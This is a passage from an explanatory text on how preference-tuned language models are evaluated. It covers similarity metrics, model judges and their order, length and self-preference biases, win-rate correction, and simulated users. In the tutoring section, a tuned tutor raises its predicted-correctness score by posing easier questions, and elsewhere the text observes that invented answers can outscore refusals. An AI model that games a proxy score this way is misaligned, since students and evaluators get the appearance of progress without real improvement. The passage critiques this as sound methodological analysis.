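To correct LawBench, Lu and colleagues had a language model flag possible errors and suggest revisions, which legal professionals then reviewed line by line. They compared JurisMA with other systems on the corrected version. The table below includes BLEURT, another reference-based metric, which uses a model trained to predict human ratings. The last column shows scores from GPT-4o acting as a judge.

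| System | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 | BERTScore | BLEURT | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JurisMA | 31.14 | 32.54 | 75.05 | 58.63 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o | 24.50 | 34.94 | 73.22 | 55.16 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.27 | 21.93 | 74.64 | 62.38 | 3.43 |
| LawGPT | 7.26 | 5.15 | 63.44 | 46.94 | 1.52 |

LawGPT, an older legal model, scores far below the other three on all five metrics. Which of those three is best depends on the metric. GPT-4o leads on BLEU-1, Qwen3-14B on BLEURT, and JurisMA on the other three. Like the hotel results, this suggests that similarity can identify a very weak system but is less reliable for choosing among good ones. JurisMA's 6.64-point lead over GPT-4o on ROUGE-L doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning, because the whole system contributed to it, including the repeated drafting and the search for statutes.

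Correcting the references was clearly better than leaving known errors in place, but it gave the developers of one competing system control over the standard. The annotators who created the data were all members of the research team. Lu and colleagues describe them as qualified legal professionals, and a member with a bachelor's degree in law supervised them. The replacement answers came from a language model that the paper doesn't name. If that model's phrasing resembles JurisMA's, JurisMA will score higher on similarity without giving better advice. The team could have reduced this concern by reporting results on the 160 unchanged questions separately, or by having outside lawyers correct the references.

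People also scored the answers of three systems. JurisMA scored higher than GPT-4o on legal soundness (4.14 to 3.54), reasoning (3.58 to 3.38) and completeness (3.66 to 2.88). These scores measure legal quality more directly than ROUGE does, but the paper doesn't report how many raters or answers there were, how closely the raters agreed, or whether they knew which system wrote each answer. It also doesn't identify the raters, so they may have been the people who built the dataset.

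One published example shows how hard it is to pick a single correct answer. A parent had driven drunk in 2011, before China made this a crime, and asked whether it would affect a child's application to an aviation school. JurisMA answered that it would not, because the law doesn't apply retroactively. GPT-4o also said that there was no criminal record, but added that a strict school might still consider the incident and that the effect "may be limited". Lu and colleagues judged JurisMA's answer the most accurate and concise. Yet when they corrected LawBench's answer to the same question, they criticised it for omitting the rules on background checks in aviation, which JurisMA's answer also omits. A parent deciding whether the child should apply might prefer GPT-4o's more cautious answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that legal consultation, unlike an exam question, allows several plausible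 answers, but their test has only one reference answer for each question.

### When a refusal counts as a bad answer

A similarity score can also rise for a reason unrelated to the quality of the answers. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) wanted a small model to answer questions about Australian court cases from a supplied text, and to refuse if the text was insufficient. They made two preference pairs from each of 1,918 questions, marking the dataset's own answer as preferred to a fixed refusal sentence when the model had the right text, and the refusal as preferred when the text came from an unrelated document.

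They tested the model, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, on 150 new questions, each with a right and a wrong text:

| Result | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the right text | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Refusals with the wrong text | 87.3% | 99.3% |
| BERTScore F1 with the right text | 0.8526 | 0.9074 |

The refusal rates are convincing evidence that the model learned what the pairs were meant to teach. The researchers know which text belongs to each question, so they know when the model should refuse, and refusals are easy to recognise.

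Maniyar and colleagues interpret the rise in BERTScore, whose confidence interval excludes zero, as higher answer quality, but a drop in refusals could account for the whole gain. Before tuning, more than half of the outputs were refusals, which have little in common with a reference answer. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals score 0.803 on average and real answers 0.909, both before and after tuning. The overall averages would then be 0.8526 and 0.9074, exactly as reported, even though the answers hadn't improved. Comparing only the questions that the model answered both before and after tuning would help show whether they did.

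Even that comparison would somewhat favour the tuned model, because the preferred answers in training and the reference answers in testing came from the same dataset. As with the hotel managers' replies, the model may have learned the style of the references as well as their content during DPO.

Maniyar and colleagues also tested the complete system, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the four passages that best fit the question. They had improved the search by attaching a short summary and details such as the document's name to each passage. Together, the better search and DPO raised BERTScore from 0.8479 to 0.8657. If the search misses the relevant passage, the model should refuse to answer, but a refusal lowers the score because it is less similar to the reference answer. A model that made up a plausible answer in the style of the dataset could score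 higher.

### Where a reference works

References are much more useful when a question has a definite answer. Lu and colleagues also tested JurisMA and seven other legal models on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a given passage. Scores on an overlap measure for such tasks ranged from 2.27 for LawGPT to 97.59 for Fuzi-mingcha, with JurisMA a distant second at 46.62. Good answers to these questions vary little, so low overlap usually means that the model answered wrongly or surrounded the right answer with other text. BERTScore results for the same models ranged only from 51.37 to 84.29, so LawGPT still scored above 50 for answers that had almost no overlap with the references.

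Correcting a clinical note is another suitable task, because the model has to find and fix the sentence with the error, which leaves few acceptable wordings. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) scores corrections by averaging ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT, citing earlier work in which these metrics correlated well with experts' judgments of corrected clinical text. It separately measures whether the model detected an error, whether it chose the right sentence and how often it flagged a correct one.

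Researchers can also use a recorded decision as the reference. One study of infertility care compared a model's choice with the treatment recorded for each patient. Matches are easy to count, but they show only whether the model agreed with the doctor, not whether another treatment would have worked better.

For tasks with many good answers, a team can check the metric before relying on it. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes a check in which two final-year medical students marked a sample of short answers as correct or incorrect, and the team measured how well BERTScore and a model judge each correlated with those marks. The team calculated the correlations across models, which tests whether a metric ranks whole systems correctly. A metric can rank systems correctly and still fail to penalize the one answer in fifty that says "safe" where it should say "unsafe",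 so a team that cares about individual errors also needs to compare the metric's scores with the human marks answer by answer.

The furniture shop from the earlier example could divide its replies in the same way. The order number, refund amount and delivery date each have one correct value, which software can check against the shop's records. Those records can't show the best way to apologise for a cracked wardrobe door and two missed deliveries, and the reply an employee once sent is only one attempt.

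## Scores from a model judge

A model judge is a language model that reads a question with one or more answers, then returns a score or picks the better answer. It can identify two very different replies as equally good, which software that counts shared words can't do, and it can score thousands of replies overnight. But its verdict comes from a language model rather than from customers, so a team that presents it as evidence about customers has to show that customers would agree.

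### Two ways to judge

In rubric scoring, the judge reads an answer and scores it on each criterion in a written list. *LexReward* uses such a rubric for the content of legal answers. Without seeing a reference answer, the judge scores four things from 0 to 1: the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. Software then averages the four scores. Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit. One answer identifies both parties (1.0), covers half the relevant facts (0.5), cites no statute (0) and reaches the right conclusion (1.0), for an average of 0.625. An answer that scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 gets the same average, though a lawyer might think very differently of the two.

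It matters who writes the criteria. *LegalRewardBench* had model judges write their own rubric before comparing two answers. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 71.8%, while that of four other models changed by less than 1.3 percentage points. A likely reason is that the models wrote general criteria, such as clarity and completeness, whereas people with legal training write criteria for the particular question.

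In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, and the team reports the tuned model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. This avoids a weakness of rubrics, which often give the same score to answers of different quality. But a win rate doesn't show how large the differences are. A tuned model could win 70% of comparisons because its replies are slightly warmer or because they avoid dangerous mistakes.

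### Order, length and self-preference

Model judges have several known biases, including sensitivity to the order of the replies. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of replies from a tuned model and an equally good untuned one. In 40 pairs it picks the first reply regardless of content, and it splits the other 160 evenly. If the tuned model's reply always comes first, that model wins 40 + 80 = 120 times, or 60%, even though it is no better.

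The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. *LegalRewardBench* averages the two results, which would give the correct 50% in this example. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) records a draw if the verdict changes with the order, which would give 80 wins, 40 draws and 80 losses.

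Results can still mislead if a team adds draws to wins. Hu and colleagues report that their tuned model was unbeaten against GPT-4o in more than 75% of comparisons. By that measure, each of the two equally good models in the example would be unbeaten in 60%. Every verdict that depended only on the order counts in the tuned model's favour. With either remedy, readers also can't tell how large the bias is unless the team publishes the share of verdicts that changed.

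Judges may also favour longer answers, which is hard to detect when the better answer is usually longer. *LegalRewardBench* contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. On average, the preferred answers are a third longer than the rejected ones, and for tasks such as predicting a prison sentence they are nearly twice as long. A judge that always picked the longer answer would therefore probably beat chance. The benchmark's prompt instructs judges to ignore length, but measuring their accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better would be a better check.

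A third bias is self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards for German medical students. Five models answered every question, and a panel of ten doctors marked the answers correct or incorrect. Nine models, including those five, then marked the same answers.

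The team compared the marks each model gave its own answers with the marks that models from other families gave them. Four of the five models marked their own answers higher, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B marked its own 4.4 points lower. In five of six comparisons, a model also gave another member of its family higher marks than models from outside the family did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. This may be because related models have the same gaps in their knowledge. A model that gives a wrong dose because it has learned the wrong fact will probably mark that dose as correct.

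*LegalRewardBench* found no such bias. When one of the two answers was the judge's own, every model examined chose it less often than the benchmark's labels marked it as better. The two studies set different tasks and measured bias against different standards, so they don't give teams a general figure for self-preference to subtract from a judge's scores.

### Training for sympathy and testing for sympathy

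A judge with none of these biases can still produce weak evidence if its instructions repeat those used to produce the training data. This happened in *Empathy by Design*, in which Umucu and colleagues tuned models to answer dementia caregivers' questions.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from material on ageing and caregiving and had an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 answer each one twice. The prompt asked for a friendly, simple answer to serve as the preferred one, and a rude, technical, prescriptive answer, twice as long, to serve as the rejected one. They then used DPO to tune three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. In their example of a training pair, the instruction is to begin with a compassionate sentence that acknowledges the user's concern. The preferred answer starts "I totally get it", and the rejected one starts "I suppose I can offer some advice".

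For the test, they used 500 other questions, which language models had also generated, along with reference answers. A model judge scored each answer for empathy, which its instructions defined as acknowledging the user's perspective or feelings and showing understanding. A judge also scored each answer's correctness against the reference. The paper doesn't name the judge. No caregivers rated or compared the answers.

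| Model | Correctness before DPO | Correctness after DPO | Empathy before DPO | Empathy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.782 | 0.696 | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.522 | 0.720 | 0.522 | 0.720 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.756 |

The paper's text doesn't match its tables for some of these results. In the text, Llama's empathy score rises from 0.71 to 0.83, a gain about four times as large as the one in the table. The team also reports that formality, its stand-in for politeness, increased across the models, but Mistral's score fell from 0.964 to 0.856. In the abstract, the team claims an advantage over Google's medical dialogue systems, but none of those systems appears in the results tables.

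A more puzzling problem is that DeepSeek's scores for correctness and empathy are identical to three decimal places, both before and after tuning, and Mistral's differ by only 0.001. Averages for two different qualities over 500 answers are unlikely to be that close. Perhaps someone copied the wrong numbers into the table, in which case at least one set of scores is missing. Or perhaps the judge gave nearly the same score whichever quality it was asked to rate, in which case it wasn't measuring empathy separately from correctness.

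Even if every number were right, the test would be circular. The preferred answers were sympathetic because the prompt required sympathy, DPO made such answers more probable, and the judge scored sympathetic answers higher under a very similar definition. A higher score shows that the output fits the training preferences, which is a first-level claim. The score would rise just as much if caregivers disliked the new style. For example, a woman who asks whether her father can safely take a second sleeping pill may not want to read first that caring for someone can be overwhelming.

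Llama's gain in empathy was also small, considering how different the two training answers were. The untuned model was probably already polite, so it had little to learn from training against deliberately rude answers.

The gain in correctness needs another explanation, because the prompt asked for accurate terminology in both answers. Apart from the rule about prescriptions, the pairs did not systematically contrast true statements with false ones. Brevity may account for some of the gain. In another of the team's tests, a judge could award 0.9 or more only if the reference supported every factual statement in the answer. A shorter answer contains fewer statements that might lack support, so a model could improve its score by writing less. Comparing answers of equal length would help test this.

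One measure, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, didn't depend on a judge. It uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade needed to understand a text. Mistral's answers dropped from grade 11.9 to 9.3, a useful simplification, but Llama's only dropped from 12.7 to 12.0, still the last year of high school.

Umucu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the models in real caregiving and plan to collect feedback from caregivers and health professionals. For now, their conclusion that the method achieves "stronger alignment with human preferences" is based on preferences the researchers wrote into a prompt.

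### When one model labels the pairs and judges the test

The overlap is more direct when the same model supplies the training preferences and judges the tuned model. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to move between small talk and tasks such as booking a hotel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared replies from their SFT model and GPT-4o-mini, judging how sensible, specific and interesting they were and how naturally they changed the subject. Its choices supplied 3,009 preference pairs for DPO. Gemini then used the same four criteria to compare the tuned model with GPT-4o.

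Yoon and colleagues chose Gemini as the judge because it was independent of the models they were testing, but by the time of the test, the tuned model had learned from Gemini's choices. The tuned model's win rate against GPT-4o was 40.9%, compared with 23.2% for the SFT model.

Ten human raters, including specialists in language technology and general users, preferred the tuned model to GPT-4o in 70.1% of 77 dialogues, a better result than it got from Gemini. Gemini could declare a tie, but the raters had to choose a winner on each criterion, so the difference doesn't show that Gemini was stricter. For example, if Gemini had called 42% of comparisons ties and 17% losses, the tuned model would have won about 70% of the comparisons that weren't ties, as it did with the human raters.

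The human result makes it unlikely that the tuned model merely learned to write replies that Gemini scores highly. GPT-4o's wordiness is also unlikely to explain the result, since the team used a prompt to control the length of its replies. But the raters compared the tuned model only with GPT-4o, so their choices don't show how much DPO contributed. The raters also used the researchers' four criteria and weren't trying to book a hotel themselves.

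Hu and colleagues relied on one model even more heavily. To stop legal models from inventing statutes, they trained on preferred answers that GPT-4-turbo helped to write. It or a similar model also drafted reference answers for the test's civil-law questions, and legal experts then revised those drafts. GPT-4-turbo also made the judgments behind the win rates. Self-preference could raise the tuned model's win rate, because that model learned from GPT-4-turbo's writing, or lower it against GPT-4o, which belongs to the same family as the judge.

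The team's training method, HIPO, runs DPO in several rounds and adds a loss term that makes the preferred answers more probable. After each round, software checks the statutes the model cites. The software drops a question from the next round if the citations are right and the answer is similar enough to the preferred one. The team used the same citation check to score the final model.

This second overlap is less worrying because the check compares each citation's name, number and wording with the actual law, so a model can't pass by adopting a particular tone. The share of correct citations from GLM4, a Chinese model with nine billion parameters, rose from 6.5% before tuning to 26.9% after SFT and 38.4% after HIPO. GPT-4o scored 16.0%. GLM4's improvement is large, but more than 60% of its citations after HIPO still contained an error.

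Hu and colleagues also compared their automatic scores with the judgments of three lawyers on samples of 100 answers. The citation check matched the lawyers' majority verdict 98% of the time. When a model scored the relevance of the statutes, the rank correlation with the lawyers' ratings was 0.82 (1 would mean the same order). For the truthfulness of legal claims, it was only 0.62. The automatic scores followed the lawyers less closely on questions that required more legal judgment. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the tuned model on truthfulness, by 9.30 to 9.08 out of 10.

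A team can avoid the overlap by adding a test whose answers don't depend on the training rubric. *LexReward* did this after using a judge's rubric scores to choose preference pairs. It tested the tuned model on five kinds of legal task, including naming the criminal charge and calculating a sum of money, and scored the results against known answers. Training on the pairs with DPO raised the average only from 57.78 to 58.13, and the scores on two of the five tasks fell. The rubric scores did help in choosing among existing answers. When software used them to pick one of five models' answers to each question, the average was 60.27, compared with 49.63 for the five models overall.

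### How closely judges match people

*LegalRewardBench* reports some of the highest figures for agreement with people. Its best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, picked the answer labeled "preferred" in 86.85% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o and 50% expected from guessing.

These figures depend on the benchmark's rule that a pair was kept only if a person agreed with the automatic score. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave the scores, and five master's students in law checked them. The rule removed mistakes, but probably also many of the pairs that are hardest to judge. If the students had rejected one pair in five, and Claude had agreed with them on half of those, its accuracy over all the pairs would be about 79%.

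The team also had people recheck 5% of the pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts. People agreed with each other, and with the automatic labels, about 80% of the time. Some of the remaining labels are therefore open to dispute, and Claude's 86.85% doesn't show that it judges legal answers better than a law student.

Even the agreement among human annotators may not be fully independent of the scoring model. In the recheck, annotators agreed with one another on 96% of the pairs that involved drafting legal documents but only 65% of those that involved legal analysis, even though the documents are long and harder to compare. The guidelines for documents let annotators read the scoring model's reasons, which may have steered them towards the same choice. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because there were few pairs.

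In the German medical study, the best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the doctors' majority verdict almost as closely as individual doctors agreed with their colleagues. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.694, while individual doctors averaged 0.709 against the majority of the other nine. The other eight models ranged from 0.327 to 0.616, so this result doesn't justify using just any model as a judge. The questions also had short factual answers, unlike a patient's request for advice.

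The doctors and the judges could both decline to mark an answer they weren't competent to assess, but most of the judges rarely did. The typical doctor declined 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never declined, and seven of the nine models declined in at most 0.51% of cases. A team that sees only a judge's verdicts can't tell which questions a doctor would have passed to a specialist.

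Agreement about which models are weak doesn't guarantee agreement about which is best. Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, took questions from a Facebook group where Bangladeshi lawyers advise the public. Gemini 2.5 Pro and human lawyers both scored four models' answers to 50 of the questions:

| Model | Judge's average score | Lawyers' average score |
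|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.61 | 4.25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.27 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.18 | 3.38 |

The judge and the lawyers ranked the same two models third and fourth but disagreed about the top two. The judge ranked a model from its own family first, by a margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The lawyers ranked GPT-4.1 Mini first. A test of their paired scores suggested a real difference (p = 0.001), but a more conservative test that compared all four models did not (p = 0.15). The lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini's answers as more complete than the other model's (4.33 against 3.88), whereas the judge gave both models 2.94 for completeness.

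A preference-tuned model and the SFT model it came from are often close in quality, so a judge that can identify a poor model may still fail to pick the better of the two.

The most relevant comparison of expert and model ratings of empathy is in *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which describes an assistant built at NatWest, a British bank, to sort customers' reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The assistant relied on prompts rather than preference tuning. The bank's experts chatted with it and answered yes-or-no questions about its performance, and GPT-4.1 rated conversations on the same qualities. The experts and GPT-4.1 agreed on 79% to 92% of ratings for compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the closing summary, but on only about 60% for empathy and the risk of frustrating the customer.

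Agreement of 60% may be no better than chance. If two raters each say "yes" 80% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Atreya and colleagues conclude that automated ratings are less dependable for subjective qualities, and they suggest that people check emotionally sensitive cases. Their experts were bank employees, so the study doesn't show whether a customer who had just lost money to a scam would agree with the experts or with GPT-4.1. But it does cast doubt on using only a model judge to measure empathy, which is what Umucu and colleagues did.

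### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true win rate. Let:

- $p$ be the true win rate, the share of pairs in which the tuned model's answer really is better.
- $q$ be the win rate that the judge reports.
- $se$ be the judge's accuracy when the tuned answer is truly better.
- $sp$ be its accuracy when the tuned answer is truly worse.

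The abbreviations come from sensitivity and specificity, the equivalent terms for a medical test. Assume that there are no ties.

The judge can give the tuned model a win correctly or by mistake. The correct wins make up a share $se \times p$ of all pairs. The mistaken ones come from the remaining $1-p$ of pairs, where the judge wrongly picks the tuned answer at a rate of $1-sp$. Adding the two gives:

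$$q = se \times p + (1-sp)(1-p) = (se + sp - 1)\,p + 1 - sp$$

Solving for $p$ gives:

$$p = \frac{q + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}$$

The formula requires $se + sp$ to be greater than 1, which means that the judge does better than chance.

Suppose the judge reports a win rate of 60% for the tuned model, with $se$ = 0.85 and $sp$ = 0.65. Then $p$ = (0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50, so the tuned model is no better than the other one. The judge correctly gives it 85% of the comparisons it should win and wrongly gives it 35% of those it should lose. Each group is half of the total, so the reported win rate is 60%.

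The judge's average accuracy isn't enough for this calculation. In each row below, the two accuracies average 75% and the reported win rate is 60%:

| Accuracy when the tuned answer is better ($se$) | Accuracy when it is worse ($sp$) | True win rate ($p$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

An unbiased judge that makes random mistakes understates the better model's lead, because its errors pull the win rate towards 50%. A judge that favours the tuned model can show a lead where none exists. A single figure such as Claude's 86.85% doesn't distinguish random errors from bias, so a team can't use it to correct a win rate.

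To estimate both accuracies, the furniture shop could have people compare the two replies to a random sample of its test complaints, without knowing which model wrote each reply. If customer-service professionals make the comparisons, $p$ estimates how often professionals would prefer the tuned model, and if the customers who complained make them, it estimates how often customers would.

The correction also increases the uncertainty. With 200 comparisons, a reported win rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. In the first example, dividing by 0.50 doubles the margin to about 14 points, even if the team knows the judge's accuracies exactly. If the team estimated each accuracy from 50 pairs, the margin would be about 21 points, giving a range of 29% to 71% for the true win rate.

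The shop should measure the judge's accuracies on the tuned model's own replies, because accuracies from another field may not apply and those from before tuning may be out of date. If DPO trains the model to write warm openings that the judge rates highly and customers don't, the judge will more often pick the tuned reply when it is worse, and $sp$ will fall.

### The case for judges

Despite these problems, judges make some useful tests practical. In the German medical study, the doctors produced about 53,000 ratings of individual answers, while the nine models produced 171,000. Checking the pairs in *LegalRewardBench* took 560 hours of human work. A developer comparing twenty versions of a model can't repeat that effort for each one, but can run a judge on all of them and ask people to assess the best few.

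With a model judge, a team can also apply the same instructions to every answer and repeat the test later, if the same version of the judge is still available. Human panels aren't perfectly consistent either. In the German study, the average kappa between two doctors was only 0.61, even though they were marking short answers and could see a reference.

There is some evidence that judges with higher measured accuracy are more useful in practice. *LegalRewardBench* had ten judges each select the best of four answers from a small model, using questions from two other legal tests. Ranking the judges by the quality of their selections gave almost the same order as the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The best selections raised the average score on the two tests from 51.0 to 54.3. The samples were small, but the two tests had their own scoring methods, so this result is less circular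 than a judge's high scores for a model it helped to train.

Model judges are most accurate when they can consult a good reference answer. In *LegalRewardBench*, a reference raised Claude's accuracy from 86.85% to 91.81% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%. Part of this gain may come from the labels, because the annotators used the same references to write their rubrics. A reference also makes the task easier, since the judge can check whether two texts agree instead of answering a hard question about the law. References helped less with drafting documents, where many versions can be good, and GPT-4o's accuracy on these tasks fell from 68.6% to 65.3% when it could see one.

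## Simulated users and predicted outcomes

A model judge scores a finished answer, but a tutor or complaints assistant holds a conversation whose success depends on how the other person responds. Researchers can replace that person with a simulated user, a language model that plays a student, patient or customer. They can also train a model to predict one feature of the person's next reply, such as whether it will be correct. Both methods seem to bring tests closer to the fourth level of claim (recipients fare better), because they produce results that look like outcomes.

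### A tutor trained on predicted replies

Scarlatos and colleagues used such a prediction to train and then test their mathematics tutor. Their data came from MathDial, a collection of dialogues about word problems that a student has got wrong. Crowd workers acted as the tutors, and GPT-3.5 simulated the students.

At each point in a dialogue, the team collected four candidates for the tutor's next remark. The crowd worker wrote one, GPT-4o generated another with the scoring criteria in its prompt, and small Llama models generated the other two with only a general instruction to act as a tutor. LLMKT, a prediction model, used the dialogue to estimate how well the student had mastered each skill the tutor's question required, then used these estimates to calculate the probability that the student would reply correctly. The team averaged this probability with GPT-4o's teaching score, which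 covers accuracy, progress and guidance, and used the results to form 9,662 preference pairs. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's remarks, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

The team tested the result on 588 other dialogues, using the same two scores:

| Source of the tutor's remark | Predicted chance of a correct reply | GPT-4o's rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |
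| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama after imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Human tutors (crowd workers) | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| Llama before tuning | 0.43 | 7.20 |

DPO clearly worked as the team intended, which supports the first-level claim that the output fits the training preferences. The paper's title refers to improving "student learning outcomes", but no student, real or simulated, replied to any of the tuned model's remarks. Scarlatos and colleagues call the absence of real students their most significant limitation.

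The evidence offered for the prediction model, LLMKT, is an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 on MathDial's test dialogues. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct student reply a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so LLMKT ranks about three in four such pairs correctly. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

That is a useful level of accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the tuned tutor would get more correct replies. AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked, so halving every prediction would leave it unchanged, and a prediction of 0.65 needn't mean that 65% of students would be right. A model can also get a good AUC by recognising strong students and easy problems, whereas the preference pairs require it to compare different remarks to the same student at the same moment. DPO favours the remarks the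 model scores highly, including those it overrates. The AUC came from dialogues that didn't involve the tuned tutor, so it can't reveal such mistakes. GPT-3.5 played the students in those dialogues, so even a perfect AUC would show only that LLMKT can predict GPT-3.5's imitation of a student.

The team also asked two university student volunteers to assess remarks at 50 points in ten dialogues, without knowing who or what had produced them. At each point, they ranked three remarks by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. The tuned model had the best average rank, 1.75, compared with 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. It also had the best average rating for teaching quality (8.55, compared with 7.36 for the tutors and 8.07 for GPT-4o), and the differences were statistically significant.

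However, the volunteers hardly agreed with each other. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06. If we ignore ties, two volunteers put a pair of remarks in the same order about 53% of the time. Agreement between LLMKT and the volunteers was about as low (0.08). An average can still reveal a real difference when individual rankings are this noisy, but the 50 points came from only ten dialogues, so they aren't 50 independent tests. The volunteers were also predicting what a student would do, so we can't use their rankings to confirm that the predictions were right.

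### How an easier question raises the score

One dialogue in the paper shows what the tuned model learned. A student is solving a problem in which Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student has worked out that a dozen sells for $60 but thinks this is the profit.

The human tutor points out that the strawberries cost money to buy and tells the student to try again. LLMKT predicts a 0.33 chance that the student will then reply correctly. GPT-4o explains that the profit on half a dozen is $5 and asks the student to recalculate the total, which scores 0.59. The tuned model's response scores 0.84. It asks what Chloe paid for half a dozen and adds, "how much is $50 divided by 2?"

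The prediction may well be right, because almost any student who can halve 50 will answer correctly, including one who still confuses income with profit. The score rises because the question is easier, even if the student has learned nothing. Scarlatos and colleagues report that asking more manageable questions is the main way their model raises predicted correctness. This can be good teaching, since a small step may help a student who is stuck, and GPT-4o's own remark had given away half the solution. But the student's next reply can't show whether the small step led to understanding. The team included the teaching score partly to discourage oversimplified remarks, yet in this case GPT-4o gave the tuned model's remark 10 out of 10, the same as its own.

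### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. A surrogate outcome is a quantity that a trial measures in place of the outcome that matters. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite blood pressure in place of strokes and tumour response in place of survival. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. They can also mislead doctors about whether a treatment works, and a short, small trial may miss the treatment's harms.

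The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test of whether a surrogate can replace the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the four conditions that researchers usually check. Applied to a tutor, they are:

1. The new tutor improves learning.
2. The new tutor increases the share of correct next replies.
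3. Students who reply correctly tend to learn more.
4. Once we know whether a student replied correctly, knowing which tutor the student had tells us nothing more about how much the student learned.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$, where $T$ is learning, $S$ is the next reply and $Z$ is the tutor. The invented figures below show how this condition can fail. Each tutor teaches 100 students, who later try a new problem without help.

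| | Tutor asks for the total profit | Tutor asks for $50 ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who reply correctly | 40 | 90 |
| … and later solve the new problem | 32 | 45 |
| Students who reply incorrectly | 60 | 10 |
| … and later solve the new problem | 18 | 2 |
| All who solve the new problem | 50 | 47 |

With either tutor, students who reply correctly are more likely to solve the new problem, so the third condition holds. But the second tutor gets more than twice as many correct replies and teaches slightly less. Students who answer the harder question correctly have an 80% chance of solving the new problem, compared with 50% for those who answer the easier one correctly.

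Scarlatos and colleagues' results don't establish any of the four conditions. Their test used predicted replies instead of actual ones, and correct replies instead of a measure of learning. The strawberry dialogue gives a specific reason to doubt that a correct reply indicates learning.

It would be unfair to reject the method just for failing Prentice's test, which requires a surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes this standard as very high and probably unrealistic. A less demanding check is to run several systems with both simulated and real users and see whether the results agree.

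### How well simulated users predict real ones

Several teams published comparisons of this kind in 2025 and 2026. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models predict each student's next message in real online chats between tutors and middle-school students. GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt answered correctly too often and wrote too formally. When the real student made an error, it made the same one only 2% of the time. Small models that the team tuned on real chats matched the students' style and behaviour much better, but the best of them reproduced only 8% of the errors. Nobody could predict every message, so the best achievable score is below 100%. Still, a tutor's main job in these chats is to correct mistakes, and a simulated student who makes different mistakes from the real one gives little evidence of how well the tutor does that.

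Simulated customers can also be too easy to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once. In the furniture shop's case, a real customer might write only "still no door", while a simulated one might open with the order number and both missed delivery dates.

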